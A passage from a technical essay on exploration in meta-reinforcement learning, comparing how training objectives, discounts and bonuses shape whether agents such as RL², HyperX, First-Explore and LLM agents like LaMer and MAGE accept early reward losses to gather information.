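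The course of training suggests that task reward came to sustain HyperX's climb, although such bonuses raise the same worry as in Lidayan and colleagues' bandits, that the agent acts this way because the bonus taught it to. HyperX first walked round the circle, then discovered the hilltop and stayed there, collecting the prediction-error bonus while its task reward fell. Zintgraf and colleagues gradually reduced both bonuses to zero. By the end, the agent no longer lingered but still climbed, as it should if task reward alone sustained the behaviour. HyperX therefore gives up reward that counts in its objective, which DREAM does not, although it needed the bonuses to discover that this was worthwhile.

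Another experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues shows that an agent can interpret the evidence correctly and still fail to learn the task. A simulated running robot had to find out whether forward or backward was the rewarded direction, but it received that reward only after moving more than 5 units from the start. An agent given the exact Bayesian belief at every step earned only −3.0 on average, compared with 824 when they added the novelty bonus. Without the bonus, the agent never learned to go far enough for its belief to become useful.

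Agents have to give up more reward in a grid of three rooms. The first hidden goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stands on it. Reaching it unlocks a second goal in another room that gives 10 per step, and reaching the second unlocks a third, back in the middle room, that gives 100. Any other step gives −0.1. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there, while HyperX left it, found the second, and left that too. Spending ten steps away from the second goal loses 101 in reward, which two steps on the third more than recover. Much of this loss comes from travel, but some comes from gathering information, because the agent has to search for each new goal.

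Zintgraf and colleagues trained and tested the hill climbers only in blocks of 100 steps. By the estimates above, walking round the circle becomes the better choice when a block has fewer than about 22 steps, because a climber would reach the treasure too late to benefit. Testing the agents in blocks that short could show whether they climb out of fixed habit, provided they knew how many steps they had.

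## E-RL² and the question of which rewards count in training

DREAM and HyperX both make detours to gather information, but only HyperX's training counts the reward it gives up on the way. E-RL², one of the agents that never learned to use the map in the bus task, came from an earlier attempt to encourage exploration by changing which rewards count. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network and inputs of RL² but set aside some episodes in each block for exploration. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as input, so it can learn from them. But when training works out how good each action was, it sets those rewards to zero. The return from step i is

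$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_E(x_j)$$

where r_j is the reward at step j, T is the last step, and χ_E is 0 in exploration episodes and 1 in all others. An action in an exploration episode can therefore gain credit only through reward that the agent earns later, and a loss there leaves the sum unchanged.

Stadie and colleagues took the idea from their work on MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task produce a good policy. Beck and colleagues note that MAML's training usually counts only the return of the policy produced by the last gradient step. Stadie and colleagues' version, E-MAML, also gives the starting policy credit for collecting data that leads to a better update.

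### Krazy World and the mazes

Krazy World is a family of grid games with eight kinds of square. Goal squares give a reward of 1 each without ending the episode, and death squares end it. Other squares block the agent, make it slide, teleport it or restore its energy. The colours and the effects of the controls can change from game to game, and the agent sees only the nine squares around it. Stepping on a death square once is a good way to identify it, but the agent loses whatever it could still have earned in that episode. This loss counts in RL² training but not in the exploration episodes of E-RL² training.

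RL² and E-RL² played three exploration episodes in each new game and were then scored on their reward in the fourth and fifth. E-RL² finished with the best scores, overtaking E-MAML after about 14 million training steps. RL² did comparatively badly, and its results varied a lot between runs. Stadie and colleagues found that it reliably reached one goal square and then did not look for others. E-RL² solved many of the 20 × 20 mazes, while RL² solved only a few. The results are averages over 64 runs with randomly drawn training settings, so they describe typical runs rather than well-tuned ones.

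The scoring favours E-RL², because it leaves out the first three episodes, while RL² was trained for reward in every episode. An agent that reliably collects one goal per episode could therefore score badly even if it does well on RL²'s training objective. But that probably doesn't explain all of RL²'s lack of exploration. Training also seems to have settled on the first rewarding behaviour it found. Stadie and colleagues' description of the game mentions no penalty for steps, so after collecting its goal the agent could have explored for the rest of the episode with little loss of reward, and any other goals it found would have raised its reward in later episodes.

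Beck and colleagues suggest that ignoring early rewards may help when an easy immediate reward keeps the agent from exploring for a larger one. However, this leaves fewer rewards to learn from. It also doesn't solve the coupling problem, which kept E-RL² from learning to explore in Liu and colleagues' tasks.

### The same behaviour under two rules

Suppose a block has two episodes. An exploring policy loses 1 in the first episode and uses what it learns to earn 3 in the second. A safe policy earns 1.5 in each.

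Under the cumulative-reward objective, exploring is worth −1 + 3 = 2 and playing safe is worth 3, so training favours the safe policy. Exploring gives up 2.5 in the first episode to gain information that adds only 1.5 in the second. The final-episode objective counts only the second episode, where exploring is worth 3 and playing safe 1.5, so training would favour exploring even if it lost 1,000 in the first episode.

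An exploring agent shows the same early loss whichever rule was used to train it. If a third episode is added, in which the agent can use the information again, exploring also scores higher under the cumulative rule, by 5 to 4.5. Training on the cumulative rule therefore favors exploring in long blocks but not in short ones. It also favors whichever of two equally informative routes gives up less reward, while training only on the final episode favors neither route.

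Whether training favors exploring depends on the weight of the first episode's reward relative to the second's. In this example, exploring gives the higher weighted total if that ratio is below 0.6. The two objectives set the ratio to 1 and 0, and other training rules use values in between.

### Which rule the main methods use

Grigsby and colleagues (November 2026) describe both cumulative reward and final-episode reward as current training objectives. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), which trains separate policies to explore and to exploit, classes RL², VariBAD and HyperX as methods that train a single policy for cumulative reward. E-RL², DREAM and MetaCURE train for final-episode reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed MetaCURE for tasks with sparse rewards.

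| Method | Task rewards in the main objective | What trains the exploration |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | All episodes | The same rewards |
| VariBAD | All episodes | The same rewards |
| HyperX | All episodes | The same rewards, plus temporary bonuses |
| E-RL² | Episodes after exploration | The same later rewards |
| DREAM | Episodes after exploration | Information about the code, minus a step penalty |
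| MetaCURE | Last episode | Information about the task, plus a share of the task reward |

MetaCURE shows why the main objective is not always enough to tell whether an early loss counts. Its exploration policy has a separate reward:

$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \log p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid \kappa, s_t, a_t) - \log p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t) + \lambda r_t$$

Here κ is the true task, c_t is the agent's experience so far, and s, a and r are states, actions and task rewards. The first two terms measure how much knowing the task, rather than only the agent's experience, improves predictions of an action's outcome. This improvement is large where the agent still has something to learn about the task. In practice, Zhang and colleagues train one predictor that is given the task and another that is given only the agent's experience, then compare their errors.

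This comparison avoids the noisy-TV problem. In one test, a region of the environment gave random sensor readings. The predictor that knew the task had an average error of 1.312 there, and the other predictor's error was about the same. The information reward therefore averaged −0.006, which gave the agent no reason to stay.

The last term makes MetaCURE an intermediate case. Losing 1 in task reward during exploration lowers the exploration policy's reward by λ, although the main objective ignores the loss. But the designer sets λ, and the value of the information does not depend on how many later episodes can use it. Zhang and colleagues included the task reward because it helps the agent identify the task, not to limit the reward lost during exploration, and in a running task it improved the final score. MetaCURE also rewards any information that identifies the task, even if that information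 cannot raise later reward, so it would reward riding the grey buses that DREAM ignores.

MetaCURE did explore efficiently when a simulated walking robot had two episodes to find and match a hidden target speed. The robot tried the possible speeds in the first episode and reached the target in the second. With PEARL, the robot tried to hold one speed for a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues scored every method only on the last episode, which again puts RL² and VariBAD at a disadvantage.

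### Discounts, step penalties and bonuses

As in the bus task, a discount can penalize exploration even when the rewards earned while exploring don't count, because exploring delays the rewards that do. At γ = 0.99, ten extra steps reduce a later reward of 3 to about 2.71 in the objective, a loss of about 0.29 even though the agent gave up no reward during those steps.

Discounting between episodes has a larger effect under the cumulative rule. In the example above, suppose each episode counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The information then adds at most 1.5 × (0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 2.25, which is less than the 2.5 the agent gives up, so exploring isn't worthwhile however long the block is. Exploring can be worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.625.

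A step penalty counts only in the episodes that the objective includes. If the exploring policy's loss of 1 came from ten steps at −0.1 each, doubling the penalty would raise the loss to 2 under the cumulative rule but have no effect under the final-episode rule.

Bonuses have the opposite effect, because they can offset an early loss before the agent has used the information it gathered. It also matters whether the bonus fades during training. Grigsby and colleagues distinguish a global novelty bonus, which shrinks over training, from an episodic one, which shrinks within each task block and resets for the next. With an episodic bonus, an agent can learn to look for new states in every new task, so its exploration after training may reflect the bonus rather than any expected gain in task reward. This is less of a worry with HyperX, whose bonuses faded to zero.

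### Reward rules for language agents

Researchers now use the same rules to train language models that make several attempts at a task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LaMer with up to three attempts per task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection and tries again, and it stops once it succeeds. The training objective sums the rewards from all attempts, but each attempt counts 0.6 times as much as the one before.

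Because the block ends at the first success, an early failure lowers the return mainly through the discount between attempts. With a discount factor of 0.6, and ignoring the discount within attempts, a success worth 1 on the first attempt is worth 0.6 on the second. Without the discount between attempts, it would be worth 1 on either, and an early failure would not lower the return as long as the model succeeded later. A factor of 0.6 worked best in the puzzle game Sokoban and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, while Minesweeper benefited from a higher one, such as 0.9.

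Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the same model trained on single attempts. The strongest version trained this way used the GiGPO algorithm. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Single attempts (GiGPO) | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
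| WebShop | Single attempts (GiGPO) | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than the other version on the first attempt in both tasks. Its objective counted that loss, but the later gains outweighed it. With successes on the first, second and third attempts weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.36, LaMer scores about 0.60 against 0.54 in Minesweeper and 0.79 against 0.74 in WebShop.

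This fits a model that gives up early reward for information, but LaMer may have started worse simply because it had practised first attempts less. To keep the total number of attempts equal, Jiang and colleagues gave the single-attempt version 24 first attempts at each training task and LaMer only eight, each followed by up to two more. In Sokoban, LaMer did slightly better on the first attempt (42.4% against 41.6%) and still gained more from later ones, so learning from failure did not always require a worse start.

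In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. Their method, MR-Search, has the model give an answer, reflect on it, and search again. By default, training counts the correctness reward for every answer, without discounting. An optional mask sets the rewards of chosen exploration episodes to zero, as in E-RL².

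A 7-billion-parameter model did worse on all seven standard question sets when the first two episodes were masked. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, fell from 43.6% to 39.4%. It improved only on ASearcher, whose questions need longer searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%. This fits the trade-off Beck and colleagues describe, in which masking discards useful feedback and may help only when the task needs a lot of exploration. But a gain of about two points on one dataset is weak evidence that masking helps on such tasks.

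Xiao and colleagues also tried the opposite change, training each answer only on its own reward. A wrong first answer that produced useful evidence got no credit for a correct second one. Average accuracy on the seven sets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, so credit for later answers helped. However, the result does not show that the model had learned to sacrifice its first answer.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward improvement instead. Each episode's reward in training is its return minus the return of the episode before, with the first compared against zero. For three episodes with returns R₁, R₂ and R₃, the sum is

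$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

A failure in the first episode lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount. Without discounting, early failure therefore doesn't reduce the total, and MAGE's objective depends only on the final episode, although every episode receives a reward. In the two-episode example, the exploring policy gets −1 and then 4, for a total of 3, while the safe policy gets 1.5 and then 0, for a total of 1.5.

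The actual training runs did use a discount, however. Yang and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.6 for each episode of delay, so the terms no longer cancel:

$$R_1 + 0.6(R_2 - R_1) + 0.36(R_3 - R_2) = 0.4R_1 + 0.24R_2 + 0.36R_3$$

With the discount, the first episode counts slightly more than the last. (Yang and colleagues' formula for the return adds some later differences more than once, which changes the other two weights but leaves the first at 0.4.) In the two-episode example, exploring is worth 1.4 and playing safe 1.5, so the discount reverses the choice. Yang and colleagues' statement that training gives the model no incentive to do well in the first two episodes is true only without the discount.

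MAGE's success rate in WebShop rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth, and in Sokoban from 40.6% to 77.3%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the improvement reward with a cumulative one, the WebShop model gained only about 0.8 percentage points over its attempts, so the improvement reward evidently helped training there. It is harder to tell whether MAGE used its first attempts to gather information, because the main measure is the share of tasks solved at least once so far. That share cannot fall, and it can rise with more attempts even if the model learns nothing from its failures.

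## First-Explore's tasks, where standard agents refuse to pay

An agent maximises cumulative reward by accepting an early loss whenever the information it gains leads to a larger reward later, but an agent trained on that objective may still not learn to do so. The clearest evidence comes from *First-Explore, then Exploit*, which Ben Norman and Jeff Clune posted in 2023 and revised for the 2024 NeurIPS conference. They built three tasks in which an agent has to lose reward before it can learn anything useful. RL² did badly in all three, and VariBAD and HyperX did badly in the two for which Norman and Clune report their scores. Their method, First-Explore, trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, and it did well in all three.

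### How training can remove exploration

Norman and Clune trace the failures to the start of training. A network with random weights may find a good option by chance, but it is no more likely to choose that option again. Exploring therefore loses reward without any later gain, so training makes it rarer. The agent then has fewer chances to learn to use what it finds, and exploring never becomes worthwhile.

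A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose exploring gives up c in immediate reward and yields information worth v to an agent that always uses it well. An agent that uses it well only a fraction p of the time gains pv − c, so exploring raises its total reward only if p is above c/v. Under the best policy, p may be far above c/v, but it starts below c/v in training. If the agent stops exploring before p reaches c/v, longer training doesn't help.

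In Liu and colleagues' coupling problem, visiting the map made little difference to reward at first, so training did little to encourage it. In First-Explore's tasks, exploring causes a clear loss of reward, so training discourages it.

### A bandit with a safe arm

The first task is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Arm 1 always gives the same known reward. Each of the other arms has its own average reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pull of those arms adds noise. In one version arm 1 gives 0.5, so trying an unknown arm gives up 0.5 on average. In the other version arm 1 gives 0, so the average loss is zero.

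A player who knew every arm's average would earn just under 150 in either version. Norman and Clune report these average totals:

| Player | Safe arm pays 0.5 | Safe arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

Raising the safe arm's payoff cut RL²'s score by more than half, even though the change cannot lower the reward from any fixed sequence of pulls. The agents from four of the five training runs pulled only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. The average implies that the fifth agent earned about 80.

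The second column shows that the same kind of network can learn to search these arms. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) likewise found that an agent trained only on reward explored ordinary three-armed bandits well. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain RL²'s failure, because Norman and Clune searched for good training settings separately for each version and trained RL² for twice as long as First-Explore when the safe arm gave a reward of 0.5.

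The information was also worth the reward given up to get it. Suppose an agent tries one unknown arm and keeps pulling it only if it then looks better than the safe arm. By my arithmetic, the first pull loses 0.5 on average and the other 99 gain about 13. But the agent has to be selective, because if it returns to unknown arms more or less at random, it loses another 0.5 on each pull. Suppose instead that it tries all nine unknown arms once, then picks the best arm on some fraction of the remaining pulls and a random arm on the rest. It does better than always pulling the safe arm only if that fraction is above about 35%.

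First-Explore's average reward stayed near zero for roughly ten pulls, then rose sharply to near the best possible. Compared with pulling the safe arm, it therefore gave up about 5 in total reward at the start and ended up with 78 more.

### Dark treasure rooms

The second task takes place on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent starts in the middle and sees only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects lie at random positions, each worth a random amount between ρ and 2. The agent collects an object's value, positive or negative, by stepping on it, and can always choose to stand still. An episode lasts nine steps, after which the objects return to the same places. A block has ten episodes.

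When ρ is −4, only a third of the objects are treasures, worth 1 on average, and the rest are traps. The average object is worth −1. An agent that finds an object can return to it in every later episode if it is a treasure and avoid it if it is a trap. With n later visits, finding the object is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\rho+2}{2} + n\,\frac{2}{2-\rho} > 0$$

where the first term is the average value of an unknown object and 2/(2 − ρ) is the chance that it is a treasure. Multiplying through by 2(2 − ρ) gives 4 − ρ² + 4n > 0, or

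$$n > \frac{\rho^2-4}{4}$$

At ρ = −4, the agent must return to an object more than three times to gain overall. An object found in the first episode allows nine returns, so it is worth −1 + 9/3 = 2 to an agent that makes all nine. An agent that returns to its treasures less than a third of the time would score higher if it didn't search for them.

The rule also implies that exploration should taper off as the block runs out. Finding a new object is still worthwhile in the sixth episode, when four returns remain, but only breaks even in the seventh.

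RL² and VariBAD almost always stood still when ρ was −4. Each scored about 0.2, the score an agent would get by checking one new square in the first episode and using the result perfectly. HyperX moved more, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it failed to exploit what it found. As its exploration bonus faded, it too learned to stay mostly still, and training it for ten times as long made no difference.

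When Norman and Clune set ρ to 0, which removes the traps, all three agents moved around and earned substantial reward. They also tried two intermediate values:

| ρ | Average value of a new object | Returns needed | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| −2.83 | −0.41 | More than 1 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| −3.46 | −0.73 | More than 2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
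| −4 | −1 | More than 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

An agent that weighed the loss against the value of the information would explore at all of these settings, because with nine returns available, exploring is worthwhile until ρ falls below about −6.3. RL² and VariBAD instead gave up most of their exploration once a new object had a negative average value, even when the loss was small, as an agent would if it responded only to immediate reward. Such an agent should stop exploring at ρ = −2, where the average value of a new object crosses zero, but Norman and Clune tested nothing between 0 and −2.83.

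First-Explore's falling score also doesn't show that it explored differently when exploring meant giving up more immediate reward, because larger traps and fewer treasures would lower the score even if its exploration never changed.

Discounting may account for part of the failure at ρ = −4. Norman and Clune ran the standard agents with the default gridworld settings of the published code, and Zintgraf and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.95 per step for their own gridworld. If Norman and Clune's agents had the same discount, a reward one episode later counted 0.63 times as much. Nine returns to a treasure would then have been worth at most about 2.5 undiscounted returns, fewer than the three needed to break even. Under the training objective, the best policy would have been to stand still rather than explore.

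The same discount cannot explain the result at ρ = −2.83, where the agent needs the equivalent of one return and the nine discounted returns are worth at least 1.7. Norman and Clune also say that other settings they tried brought no improvement. This milder case is therefore better evidence for the trap than the more dramatic one, although they give it less attention.

### Ray Maze

In the third task, an agent navigates a randomly generated maze, using 15 distance readings to detect walls and goals. Each maze has three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The agent cannot tell which reward a goal gives until it steps on it, and only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts. A block has four episodes.

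A visit to a new goal has an expected immediate reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the goal turns out to be good, the agent can collect 1 from it in each of the n remaining episodes, so the visit is worth −0.4 + 0.3n in total:

- In the first episode, −0.4 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.5.
- In the second, −0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.2.
- In the third, −0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = −0.1.

The best policy tries a goal in the first episode, tries another in the second if the first was bad, and then stops exploring. It earns 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. A third attempt would have the same immediate loss as the earlier ones, and is a mistake only because fewer episodes remain in which to benefit from a good goal.

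RL² and VariBAD earned exactly 0 in every training run because they learned to turn on the spot, which avoids every goal. HyperX averaged 0.07, and four of its five runs barely moved. First-Explore averaged 0.47. An agent that explores only in the first episode can earn at most 0.5, so First-Explore played almost perfectly if it followed that schedule.

Norman and Clune trained the standard agents on Ray Maze for 10 hours and First-Explore for 75. They stopped training the standard agents early because those agents had settled on their final behaviour, and they show that more training did not help in the dark rooms. Ray Maze also has no version without the immediate loss, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than the other two tasks. An agent that cannot learn to navigate the maze would also earn nothing.

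### Two policies and a switch chosen after training

First-Explore's two policies share one transformer except for its final layer. In each training block, the explore policy plays a series of episodes. After each one, the exploit policy plays a single episode, using everything the explore policy has found so far. The agent then discards the exploit episode, so later decisions depend only on the explore episodes.

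An explore episode counts as a success if the exploit episode that follows earns more than any earlier one in the block. An exploit episode counts as a success if it matches or beats the best so far. Training makes a copy of the network more likely to repeat the actions taken in successful episodes, and the copy periodically replaces the original. The explore policy's own reward doesn't affect whether an explore episode counts as a success, so the policy isn't penalized for stepping on a trap. This is how First-Explore avoids the training trap.

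Norman and Clune combine the two policies only after training. They test different numbers of exploration episodes, k, on newly sampled tasks and keep the one with the highest total reward. In the dark rooms with ρ = −4, First-Explore explored for two episodes and exploited for eight. It averaged 2.0, slightly more than 1.78, the most a player could earn by exploring perfectly once and then only exploiting, but its median run was about equal to that maximum, at 1.8.

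The search for k takes account of the reward lost while exploring and the number of episodes left. If either changed, a new search could pick a different k without retraining the networks. But the designers run this search separately from training, and it gives one k for the whole task distribution, so First-Explore explores for just as long after finding a large treasure as after finding nothing. Neither policy compares the reward an informative action gives up with the value of the information, so First-Explore's early losses are not evidence that a trained agent has learned to make that comparison.

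Norman and Clune suggest that an agent could learn a rule for when to switch from exploring to exploiting. ICPE, the bandit agent that Russo and colleagues trained, has such a rule, but its training ignored the arms' payoffs, so the rule doesn't account for the reward given up by exploring.

First-Explore's exploration is also short-sighted, because each explore episode is judged only by its effect on the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune compare this to exploring a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as walking through one quarter of the plain, but on the following days the explorer has to cross more familiar ground to reach new ground.

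Norman and Clune's most serious reservation is about safety. The explore policy is not trained to avoid negative reward, so a designer cannot discourage a dangerous action just by penalising it. Their example is a robot chef that tries a new recipe and endangers people or damages the kitchen. They propose adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training. But a penalty large enough to matter could bring back the original problem if it outweighed the reward for exploring before the exploit policy had learned to use the results.

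### Why training found arm 11

Wang and colleagues' agent, also an RL² agent, learned to pull arm 11 despite the immediate loss. No experiment has tested the differences between its bandit task and Norman and Clune's tasks one at a time, so any explanation of why the agent succeeded is an inference.

The tasks are better compared by how well an agent must use the information it gains before exploring stops reducing its total reward. The size of the immediate loss is not enough for this comparison. Pulling arm 11 in Wang and colleagues' task gave up 0.85, more than trying an unknown arm in the safe-arm bandit, but payoffs in their task were also larger.

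| Task | Immediate reward given up | Reliability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 11 | 0.85 | About 15% |
| Bandit with a safe arm at 0.5 | 0.5 per arm | About 35% |
| Dark rooms at ρ = −4 | 1 per object | 33% |
| Ray Maze, first episode | 0.4 | 44% |

These percentages measure slightly different skills, but the agent trained on arm 11 needed the least improvement, because a blind guess already found the target 10% of the time.

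The information from arm 11 was also certain and usable on the next pull, and because a block had only five pulls, few other choices could obscure the connection between pulling that arm and the later reward. By contrast, in the safe-arm bandit, 99 noisy pulls follow the first, and in Ray Maze the agent has to find its way back to a goal.

An agent that avoided arm 11 could also still learn, because it sometimes hit the target while pulling ordinary arms and could learn to keep pulling it. But an agent that pulls only the safe arm, or stands still in a dark room, sees nothing it could learn to exploit.

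Finally, Wang and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for varying its choices, and lowered the bonus's weight from 1.0 to 0 during training. In a simple one-step model, a bonus with weight w leads the agent to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(q/w), where q is the action's expected reward. At w = 1, an agent that could not yet use what arm 11 reveals would still pull it about 0.43 times as often as any particular ordinary arm. Zintgraf and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their gridworld. In a dark room with ρ = −4, stepping onto a new square loses about 0.1 on average, so at that weight the agent would be about 20,000 times less likely to take the step than to stand still. The real algorithms are more complicated than this model, but the difference is large enough to matter.

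A researcher could test for the trap directly by training RL² with the safe arm's reward at 0 until the agent searched well, then raising that reward gradually to 0.5 as training continued. If the agent kept exploring, the obstacle would lie in how training begins. If it returned to the safe arm, the problem would have to lie in the objective or the algorithm, because the agent had already learned how to use the information.

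### Whether AdA gives up early reward

Norman and Clune suggest that the problem may affect much larger agents, such as AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA is a transformer agent trained by meta-RL in simulated 3D worlds, where it often has to discover hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. It gets several attempts at each task and adapts about as quickly as people do.

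According to Norman and Clune, AdA's developers at DeepMind noted that it always maximised the reward of the current episode. The developers' own claim is narrower. They found that AdA's scores on the first attempt were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight, across the whole range of test tasks. AdA receives the number of attempts as an input, so it could have explored more when it had longer to use the information.

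This tests a single trained agent at different horizons, which most of the earlier experiments don't do, but the result is hard to interpret. The team says that the same first attempt may be optimal in these tasks however many attempts follow, or that training may have fallen short. If looking for the solution is also the quickest way to earn reward, as in VariBAD's grid, an agent with eight attempts has no reason to start differently from one with fewer. Training also used at most six attempts per task, so AdA had never trained with eight.

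The DeepMind team adds that the training did not specifically encourage agents to give up early reward and may have discouraged it, because it counted rewards from every attempt and discounted later ones. The result is therefore consistent with Norman and Clune's account but is only weak evidence for it. A stronger test would use tasks in which the best first attempt is known to depend on how many attempts remain.

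### Related failures and fixes in language models

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trap in language models that have to ask questions before they answer. Their paper, *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, separates the skill of choosing informative questions from that of updating beliefs based on the answers. As in the coupling problem, a model can hardly learn either skill without the other.

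They prove that when both skills are weak, each training step can improve them only slightly. If I measures how informative the questions are, C how well the model absorbs the answers, and η is the step size, then approximately

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where α, β_I and β_C are positive constants that depend on the task. When C is close to zero, training can hardly improve the questions at all, however valuable good ones would be.

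In one test, Zou and colleagues used a medical task in which a model questions a simulated patient. They replaced every patient answer with "Unknown" and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Before reinforcement learning, it fell from 41.25% to 30.5%, and afterwards from 61% to 55.5%. Training made the model more accurate but less dependent on the patient's answers.

Their fix, AReW, labels each question by whether it drew out new information and each belief update by whether it moved towards the truth. Training then shifts credit from steps with bad labels to steps with good ones. In a task about inferring a user's preferences, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% with ordinary training to 32% with labels for questions only, and to 80.3% with labels for both. The large second gain suggests that poor use of the answers was a major obstacle, as Norman and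 Clune's account would predict. But asking questions in these tasks did not directly reduce the reward, so the experiments are closer to the coupling problem than to a refusal to give up immediate reward. The labels also credit questions for drawing out information regardless of how much reward the agent gives up to ask them.

A pretrained language model may be less vulnerable to Norman and Clune's trap because it can already make some use of its history. This would help explain why Jiang and colleagues could train LaMer on a cumulative objective without its exploration collapsing. They also found that the form of the model's memory mattered. In Minesweeper, the model succeeded within three attempts 69.5% of the time when it kept only a record of its earlier attempts, and 80.5% of the time when it kept only its written reflections on them.

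Cumulative rewards do not always work for such models, as the WebShop comparison with MAGE's improvement reward showed. But in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained with cumulative rewards succeeded 89.8% of the time, close to the 91.4% achieved with the improvement reward. Neither comparison varied the immediate loss from exploring, so the difference can't be attributed to the trap.

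*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes the opposite fault, paying too much for information. A model had to choose one of 14 options and could pay to inspect them first. Both the original model and a trained version found the leading option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The original still inspected all 14, spending 134 and ending with −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight, having spent 27, and kept 66.29. It explained that "any additional scouting would only reduce my net value" unless it found something dramatically better, which it thought unlikely.

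The trained version's eight inspections cost about 3 each on average, while the original model's last six cost about 18 each, so it made sense for the trained version to stop after eight. Unlike First-Explore, the trained version was a single policy that decided for itself when to stop paying. But this is one pair of runs, chosen to illustrate the difference, and the reason a model states may not be what determined its choice. Repeating the task with cheaper inspections after the eighth would show whether the trained version stopped because of the price.

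## Exploration when later episodes do not count

If an agent tries uncertain options because the information will help it earn more reward later, it should stop trying them when later reward does not count in training. Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested this prediction in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed that an agent trained only on task reward learns to explore under three conditions: the task repeats, so information stays useful; the agent remembers what happened; and training credits an action for reward in later episodes. They then removed these conditions one at a time.

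"Greedy" here means that the objective has no bonus for exploring. The objective normally still counts later reward, whereas a greedy bandit player always takes the arm that looks best now.

### Three conditions, removed in turn

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, with a set of added weights that the experimenters trained. It read a record of past actions, observations and rewards, and gave each available action a value, Q. In testing it took the action with the highest value. Training used deep Q-learning, which moves the value of each recorded action towards a target

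$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

where r is the reward and h′ is the record after the action. Between episodes, γ is a separate number, the episode discount, which was normally 0.9. Setting it to zero removes all credit for later episodes.

In the bandit task, each of three arms had its own fixed probability of winning, and each pull counted as an episode. The other task, Frozen Lake, was a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal on step t earned 1/t. After each episode the task block ended with probability 1/n, so blocks lasted n episodes on average. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who knows the answer gets 1. The standard agent had n = 30 and a memory of 1,024 tokens (the units in which the model reads its record).

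| Change to the standard agent | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block of 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Mean block of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Mean block of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | No appreciable loss | 0.408 |

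The scores cannot establish Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. When every bandit lasts for one pull, the arms change before the agent can use what it learned, so every player scores zero on average however much it explores. Thompson sampling keeps exploring regardless of the horizon, yet its score fell from 0.614 to −0.066 over the same range of block lengths. Similarly, an agent with almost no memory may still try different arms, but it forgets the results.

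Removing credit for later episodes is a better test. The blocks still average 30 pulls and the agent still remembers them, so information is as useful as before, but training no longer rewards the agent for gathering it. In the bandit, the agent did about as well as it had with that credit, contrary to the prediction that exploration would vanish.

### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

Without credit for later pulls, the network's estimate of an arm's value should settle at the arm's expected immediate reward, given the results so far. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the estimates instead vary like random draws from the rewards an arm might give, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. An arm the agent knows little about would then sometimes get the highest estimate by chance, and the agent would try it. As the agent gathered evidence, the estimates would vary less and it would come to choose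 one arm consistently. The agent would therefore explore sensibly without ever considering how the information could increase later rewards.

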